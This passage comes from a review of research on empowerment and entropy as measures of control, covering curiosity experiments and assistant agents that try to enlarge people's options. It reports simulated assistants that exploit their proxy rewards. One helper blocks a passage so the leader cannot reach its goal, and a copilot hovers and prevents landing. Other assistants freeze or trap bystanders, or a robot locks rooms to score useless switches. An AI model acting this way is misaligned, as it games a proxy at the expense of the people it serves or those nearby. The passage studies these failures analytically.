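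A person in the random region can choose between leaving and seeing another random picture, which gives 1 bit of one-step empowerment. At most points on the main path, the three discs lead to three different places, which gives 1.58 bits. But if someone clicks at random, the predictive entropy is about 4.66 bits in the random region and 1.58 bits on the path.

People kept going back to the random region. Those who had found only the 2-franc goal did so persistently over the remaining rounds, which makes sense if they hoped to find a better one. But some who had already found the 4-franc goal, the highest available, also kept exploring there. A model in which people seek rarely visited pictures predicted their actions better than models in which they seek surprise or information gain.

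The result shows that people sometimes spend time on variety they cannot control. It doesn't show that a model based on empowerment would have done worse, because the researchers did not test one. The finding fits the star machine results, where the random machine became more popular when the question was about play. Children may be especially drawn to such variety, since Brändle, Kessler and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, cite earlier findings that children seek out uncertainty more than adults do.

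Novelty-seeking describes the behaviour of participants who kept exploring after finding the best goal, but the extra exploration earned them nothing and took time. Similarly, a good fit between empowerment and people's choices would show that empowerment describes those choices, not that an agent should maximise it. Whether an agent should do so depends on its purpose and surroundings. Dai and Gopnik's link between empowerment and correct answers is somewhat more relevant because it concerns success at a task, but it is a correlation in two tasks where the goal was to find a rule.

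### Learning a cause as a gain in empowerment

Yiu and colleagues also use empowerment to explain how children learn about causes. On the interventionist view of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. An agent that looks for strong links between its actions and their results will therefore tend to find causes. The researchers argue that a more accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that increasing empowerment makes the model more accurate.

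Learning alone does not change empowerment as defined earlier, which depends on what the world allows. But it can increase empowerment calculated from the learner's own predictions. Suppose a remote control has eight buttons for eight pictures, and a child doesn't know which button shows which picture. To the child, every button is equally likely to show any picture, so the calculated empowerment is zero. After trying one button, the child can choose between a known picture and an unknown one, which gives 1 bit. Empowerment rises to 2 bits after three buttons and to the full 3 bits after seven. If the screen showed pictures at random, experimenting would never produce such a gain.

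This helps to explain why a child would experiment. It may also reduce searching, because a child can begin by looking for actions that go together with results instead of comparing every possible causal model, which is impractical. Yiu and colleagues cite an experiment in which two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car into a block, which made a light come on. The children later did the same to turn on the light. When the car had moved by itself, they did not try this, even though they looked towards the light in anticipation.

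Gaining causal knowledge does not always increase empowerment. A pedestrian who discovers that the button at a crossing is disconnected has a more accurate model, but learns that they have less control than they thought. Learning that the moon causes the tides gives nobody control over either. Yiu and colleagues reply that causal knowledge can concern interventions that are possible only in theory, but such interventions do not add to what an actual agent can do. They also acknowledge that there is still no formal connection between causal learning and empowerment.

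### Is a controllable device just easier to learn about?

The star machine results do not rule out the possibility that people prefer controllable devices because there is something to learn about them, rather than because they want control. The machine whose slots determined the size had the most interesting rule, while the random machine had no rule to discover beyond its randomness. Ease of learning alone would favour the machine that always makes the same size, but that machine was not the favourite for work in either group.

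The gambling rooms provide better evidence against this explanation. Before the game, students practised until they could state each machine's token probabilities to within 0.2. The rooms without control were also simpler, since both machines behaved the same way. When the computer played, students knew in advance that it would alternate between the machines, so they had no more to learn than when they played themselves. Learning therefore does not easily explain why students preferred to play themselves when the machines differed.

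A stricter test would remove the need to learn. *Substance use and the value of control* describes a later version of the task that displays each machine's probabilities as a pie chart. However, participants know that the colours' values will change, so they still have a practical reason to want control.

Researchers can also look at what people do once they have mastered a device. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* models a learner who moves on when progress slows, whereas someone who values control would have a reason to keep using the device. Yiu and colleagues cite studies from the 1970s in which infants learned to move a mobile or switch on lights by kicking or turning their heads. The infants kept doing so after they stopped watching the result, apart from a brief glance to check that it still worked. That looks more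 like an interest in control than in learning, although the infants may also have been checking whether the connection had changed.

A machine with predictable but uncontrollable variety would separate the explanations more clearly. It could make a big, a medium and a small star in a fixed order, whichever slot someone used. If people liked it as much as the machine whose slots determined the size, being able to learn a machine's pattern could explain the preference. If they still chose the controllable machine, even with nothing in particular to make, that would be stronger evidence that they value control itself.

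## Assistants that enlarge another person's options

An assistant that doesn't know what somebody wants can try to help by leaving that person more options, as a parent does for a child by taking away a stair gate. To do so, the assistant needs a way to measure the person's futures, and it may again measure either their variety or the person's control over them.

### A pet behind a fence

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent and a pet that moves at random on a grid. The agent can open or close a fence by pressing a lever in one corner. The fence never blocks the agent, but when closed it keeps the pet on its own side. The agent follows the maximum occupancy principle, in which β sets the weight of the residual entropy of the next state. Since the state includes the pet's position, the pet's random steps count towards that entropy.

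With β = 0, the agent got no reward from the pet's movements, so the lever was just one more action to vary, and the fence was open about half the time. With α = β = 1, the fence was open nearly all the time. The agent gave up some variety in its own actions for more variety in the pet's position. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism that gives the pet more freedom, "as measured by the pet's state entropy".

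On open ground, the pet chooses among nine moves, which gives 3.17 bits per step. If a closed fence works like a wall, a pet beside it has six moves, or 2.58 bits. Opening the fence therefore adds 0.59 bits for each step the pet spends beside it.

Whether the pet has gained control depends on what causes its steps. If the pet chooses them, anyone who knew its choices could predict where it would go, so all the added variety is control. The open fence also raises the pet's empowerment, because the pet can reach more cells. If a breeze moved the pet instead, the pet would gain only room to drift, but the agent's score would be the same. The agent would therefore open the fence just as readily for an object that makes no choices.

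The agent would do less for a pet with a fixed destination. If the pet always takes the shortest path towards a bowl on the other side of the fence, the agent can predict every step whether the fence is open or closed, so the pet adds no entropy either way. The agent therefore has no reason to leave the fence open, even though an open fence would increase the pet's empowerment and let it reach the bowl.

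### Variance in place of empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), added a person's empowerment to an assistant's reward:

R(s) = R_original(s) + c E_human(s).

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much the person's empowerment counts. Calculating empowerment took too long for an assistant that had to learn while somebody was using it, so Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the end states in a few random simulated futures.

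The variance of the end state works as a substitute for empowerment if the noise is the same everywhere. Suppose the person's actions contribute variance σ² to a Gaussian end state and noise contributes v. The total variance is σ² + v, and the mutual information between the actions and the end state is ½ log₂(1 + σ²/v). If v is the same in every situation, both rise with σ², so they rank situations in the same order. Du and colleagues state that their substitute assumes noise that is uniform and small compared with the effects of the actions, and that it is sensitive to noise that differs between states.

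An assistant that maximises the variance of a wheelchair user's future position would take the user from a dry floor onto an icy one, where the user has less control. On the dry floor, the user's steering contributes a variance of 4 and noise contributes 1, so the total is 5 and the user has 1.16 bits of influence. On the icy floor, steering contributes 1 and skidding contributes 9, so the total is 10 but the user has only 0.08 bits of influence.

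Variance can also mislead when there is no noise, because it depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Two equally likely destinations 10 metres apart have a variance of 25 and offer 1 bit of control. Eight destinations in a row, 1 metre apart, have a variance of only 5.25 but offer 3 bits. Entropy would rank these cases correctly.

In the first experiment, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid. A robot could move the blocks but didn't know which cell the person wanted to reach. Du and colleagues compared their method with goal inference, in which the robot guesses the goal from the person's movements. They estimated empowerment by counting the different end states in 1,000 simulated futures, much as Salge and colleagues had done. The table shows the success rate over 100 trials and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

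| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---:|---:|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, right one missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Count of end states | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Variance of end states | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

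Goal inference was fastest when the robot had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. When inference failed, the robot had put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no further clues. A robot that valued the person's options would have moved the block.

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site with three thrusters. A copilot could override the player's commands. It earned a reward for successful landings but couldn't see the landing site, so it had to infer the location from the player's last 20 inputs. One version also received a bonus for the variance of the lander's final position over ten random simulated flights. Twenty people landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with a copilot trained without the bonus.

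The bonus also helped most of the simulated pilots. One that pressed the wrong control 30% of the time landed in 11.6% of attempts on its own, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the copilot that received the bonus. The two copilots did about equally well with a pilot that tended to repeat its last command.

Players can land better without having more control. The player and the copilot fly the same craft, and the bonus measures how widely the craft's possible future states spread out from its current one. If the random commands in the simulated flights go straight to the thrusters, a copilot that ignored the player would earn the same bonus in the same state. Players rated their control higher with the bonus, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the copilot made the lander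 more stable but left them less control over the sideways thrusters.

When Du and colleagues made c too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing. They attribute this to an excessive preference for stability. A lander on the ground also has few places left to go, so landing ends the variety that the bonus rewards. Exact empowerment would create the same problem, because a person who has reached a destination may want fewer options than one still on the way.

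### Counting what another agent can reach

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers to increase the choices of another agent, which they call the leader. They defined choice in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of future states S′ that the leader may reach in n steps.
- Entropic choice is H(S′|s), the predictive entropy of the leader's future state.
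- Immediate choice is H(A|s), the entropy of the leader's next action.

All three use the leader's own habits as the action probabilities, so a helper can estimate the quantities by watching what happens. To estimate the leader's empowerment, the helper would need to know every action open to the leader and have a simulator to try them in.

In a deterministic world, entropic choice equals what this report calls the leader's realised influence, because there is no residual entropy to subtract and the action probabilities come from the leader's habits. Franzmeyer and colleagues equate it with empowerment under these conditions. The logarithm of discrete choice does equal empowerment in a deterministic world, as long as the leader's habits give every action sequence some probability.

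Neither equality holds in a noisy world. There, a helper that maximised entropic choice would take the leader from the quiet room into the random one. Immediate choice leaves out the noise, but it counts buttons that do nothing as choices. It equals the entropy of the next state only if every action reliably leads to a different state.

The helper's own movements raise another difficulty, because they also change the future state. A helper could increase the total entropy just by wandering about. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid this by calculating the entropy of the future state given the helper's actions:

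H(S′|A_helper, s) = H(S′, A_helper|s) − H(A_helper|s).

This removes the variety that the helper creates for itself, but it keeps any variety that comes from chance as well as the variety that comes from the leader's choices.

In one test, a door separated the leader from an apple. The door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch at the other end of the grid. The helper learned to stand there when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the leader's later choices. When it looked only a short way ahead and gave those choices little weight, it did nothing useful.

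In another test, the door was always open and the apple, the only thing the leader wanted, lay at the closed end of a narrow passage. A helper with a short horizon and a high weight on the future stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader would have had fewer choices inside. The grid was deterministic, so subtracting noise would not have helped.

Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' method on both tests with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. The helper opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the passage clear at horizons of 1 and 2, so the method worked in both tests only at a horizon of 2. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the estimate mixed the helper's options with the leader's.

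For larger worlds, the researchers used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a cooperative partner, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of its maximum and its reward was 94% of the maximum. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 19% and 4%. A helper trained only to raise the leader's immediate choice eventually collected about as many apples for the leader as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers that protected the leader's choices were better at keeping it from being caught than helpers that shared its reward. The researchers think this was because choice gave the helpers feedback at every moment, whereas the reward came mainly when somebody caught the leader.

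The method also worked in a non-spatial task, in which a helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers with different tastes. When the helper maximised their entropic choice, the consumers failed to get something they wanted in about 8% of attempts, the same rate as when it knew their tastes. They failed in 34% of attempts when it handed out resources at random.

These results support the idea that keeping options open often helps an agent whose goal is unknown. They provide little evidence on whether the helper needs to distinguish control from variety, because none of the tests included a region with strong noise. Immediate choice also has a drawback unrelated to noise. A leader walking straight towards the only apple it wants has low action entropy, so a helper could raise its own score by keeping the leader undecided.

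*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) keeps the subtraction that these substitutes leave out. The assistant maximises a person's realised influence on future states and plans ahead for situations in which that influence will be high. It earns no reward for noise or for helping someone who always does the same thing in the same situation. Such a person's behaviour can still carry information if they want different things on different days.

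### From attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues bring those different wants into the calculation. Suppose somebody takes a lift to one of four floors, and an observer considers each floor equally likely to be the one they want. Goal attainment is the probability that the rider would reach each floor if they wanted to go there. Goal revelation is how much the observer learns about the rider's goal G by watching the lift's whole path:

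I(G; path|s) = H(G|s) − H(G|path, s).

If the lift works perfectly, attainment is 100% and goal revelation is 2 bits. The preprint proves that the quantities always form a chain:

floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment.

The last step is the usual limit on realised influence, applied here to the whole path and to actions that can respond to events.

The goal can affect the lift only through the buttons the rider presses, so the lift's path can't contain more information about the goal than about the presses. Realised influence is therefore at least as high as goal revelation. The two are equal if the goal fully determines what the rider does in each situation. Any randomness in the rider's behaviour may add influence unrelated to the goal.

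The floor comes from a simple way of guessing. The observer assumes that the rider wanted the floor they reached. If riders reach the floor they want with average probability c, the guess is right at least that often. A result called Fano's inequality then limits how uncertain the observer can still be. For N equally likely goals that no path can satisfy together, the simplest version of the bound is

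goal revelation ≥ log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1),

where h(c) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability c. The formula applies when c is at least 1/N, and below that the bound is zero. For four floors and a success rate of 90%, it gives 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits.

A path can fail to reveal a goal because different goals lead to the same behaviour, or because different behaviours lead to the same path. For example, if a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, the path reveals at most 1 bit about the goal.

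The chain implies that if people can attain their goals, the other quantities must be reasonably high, but high empowerment does not guarantee that anyone can attain anything they want.

### Seven useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues demonstrate this with a person who stands in a hall with four rooms and wants to enter one of them. The hall also contains a board with seven switches that matter to nobody. At each of three steps, the person may try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. A robot can either activate the switches and lock the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches.

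If the switches work, each step has eight distinguishable results, because the person can flip any of the seven switches or change nothing. Three steps therefore allow 8³ = 512 paths, and the person's empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. If the rooms are open, the person can enter any of the four at the first, second or third step and then has to stay there, or can remain in the hall throughout. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore activates the switches and leaves the person unable to enter any room.

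The original definition of empowerment, which depends only on the endpoint, gives the same ranking. After three steps the person may have flipped none, one, two or three of the seven switches, which gives 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 possible boards, or 6 bits. With the rooms open, the person can end up in five places, which gives 2.32 bits.

| Quantity (bits, except the last row) | Switches work | Rooms open |
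|---|---:|---:|
| Empowerment over the path | 9.00 | 3.70 |
| Empowerment over the endpoint | 6.00 | 2.32 |
| Path entropy, all twelve actions equally likely | 7.85 | 3.35 |
| Path entropy, person pursuing one of four equally likely goals | 0 | 2.00 |
| Goal revelation | 0 | 2.00 |
| Probability of attaining the goal | 0% | 100% |

This world is deterministic, so the largest attainable path entropy equals path empowerment. An assistant that maximised this entropy would make the same mistake, and so would one that simulated random actions. Subtracting noise can't help, because the person really does control the switches and there is no noise to subtract.

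Entropy ranks the two interfaces correctly only when we compute it for a person pursuing one of the four goals. That person keeps trying to enter a room, so the switch board produces a single path, while open rooms produce four, one for each goal. In this example, path entropy equals the amount that the path reveals about the goal. Random pictures on a screen in the hall would add to path entropy without revealing anything about the goal.

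Adding more switches and more steps raises the useless board's score, so the margin can be arbitrarily large. With four goals, five switches are enough to reverse the ranking. However, this comparison uses scores at a single starting state, and an assistant that added up scores over a longer period might choose differently.

A defender of empowerment could object that someone might care about the switches. If so, the switches belong on the list of goals, and the result changes. But someone then has to supply that list, and empowerment was meant to avoid this kind of task-specific choice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the list, and that a robot that maximised attainment could exploit how the list was written.

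### A machine with its buttons swapped

Goal revelation also has a weakness. Suppose a machine makes tea or coffee and a customer is equally likely to want either. The machine delivers the drink on the label 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. An observer who sees a drink knows exactly what the customer wanted, and one who sees an empty tray learns nothing about it, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

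Now suppose someone swaps the wiring, so that the tea button makes coffee and the coffee button makes tea. A customer who trusts the labels never gets the right drink, so the success rate falls from 90% to zero, and the lower bound in the chain from 0.53 bits to zero. An observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, because they can infer from a cup of coffee that the customer wanted tea.

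Entropy and empowerment don't reveal the swap either. With both wirings, coffee and tea each appear 45% of the time and the tray stays empty 10% of the time, so the predictive entropy is 1.37 bits. The residual entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases, which leaves 0.9 bits of empowerment.

How much this matters depends on whether the customer can learn. After one wrong drink, they could start pressing the other button and succeed 90% of the time again. Empowerment measures what somebody could do with the machine, so by that measure the customer has lost only one drink to the swap. The zero applies to a customer who keeps following the labels. If the machine reassigned its buttons at random before every press, nobody could learn which button gives which drink, and empowerment would fall to zero as well.

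Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a bound that a company might calculate from records of how people use a system. It needs the share of attempts in which people attain the goal they are pursuing, P, and the average number of goals that an attempt satisfies, K. Goal revelation is at least

P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)].

For four floors, a 90% success rate and one floor per trip, this again gives 1.37 bits. A lift that always went to a wrong floor would still score log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits, because its path would rule out one goal. One therefore has to check that P is higher than chance. The preprint recommends the bound for monitoring only, because a system rewarded for a high score might distort the records.

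### Fifty thousand random states

The switch board and the swapped buttons are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve the current goal.

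The chain held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.59 bits, goal revelation 0.50 bits, and the floor set by attainment 0.27 bits. Most of the uncertainty about the goal came from actions with unreliable results. Different goals that led to the same action accounted for only 0.14 of the 2.32 bits an observer could have learned.

Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but two unrelated scores would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time. Many disagreements were also close. The state with the highest goal revelation ranked, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

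As the researchers warn, the agreement is probably higher than it would be in practice. Every outcome in these worlds was a possible goal, so they had no useless switches, and they had no swapped buttons either. Agreement also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. The simulation did not include predictive entropy, so it doesn't show how often a measure of variety would have picked the same states. According to the preprint, a language model carried out the derivations and wrote the code under an author's direction. Readers can check the switch board and swapped buttons examples by hand, but the percentages depend on that code.

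### People nearby

An assistant that gives one person more control may take control away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this on a five-by-five grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant learned either to increase the user's influence over future states or to help the user reach a goal. Its reward did not account for the bystander.

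The researchers count an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's influence, added up over a run, is lower than with an assistant that acts at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 generated layouts for each type of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's influence | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
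| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Because the definition sets no minimum size for the loss, an assistant that affected the bystander no more than a random one would still fall below the random one in about half of the layouts by chance. Most of the percentages are fairly close to half, so they are weak evidence of systematic harm. The 96% is much stronger evidence. The layouts were also unusual, because each started with boxes around the user and the generator tried to keep other boxes off the bystander's path.

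Individual runs from the worst layouts show how the harm can happen. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stayed in it. A third could have freed a bystander from a corner by moving a box, but left it in place because the user never needed to go there. The assistant that could freeze people did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

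Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. They think the other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because it already expected random movement when it calculated the user's influence. But under the formula for mutual information, a bystander who wanders into the user's way adds to the residual entropy of the user's future, so freezing that bystander could also raise the user's score. A reward for future-state entropy could instead discourage freezing, because the disturbance would add variety to the user's future.

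They chose to measure influence rather than count reachable states because a person may still be able to reach the same states without controlling which one they end up in. For example, if a carer decides which room a wheelchair user goes to, every room is still within reach, but the user no longer controls which one they go to.

The published calculation captures only part of such a loss. It tries each possible first action, has everyone, including the assistant, act at random until three steps have passed, and records where the bystander ends up. The estimate therefore reflects lasting changes, such as a box in the way, but not how the trained assistant would respond to the bystander's next move.

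Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence. They used 110 layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. Maximising the sum instead increased the bystander's influence in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. The researchers chose to weight the two people equally, and they acknowledge that the measure does not determine whose control should count for more.
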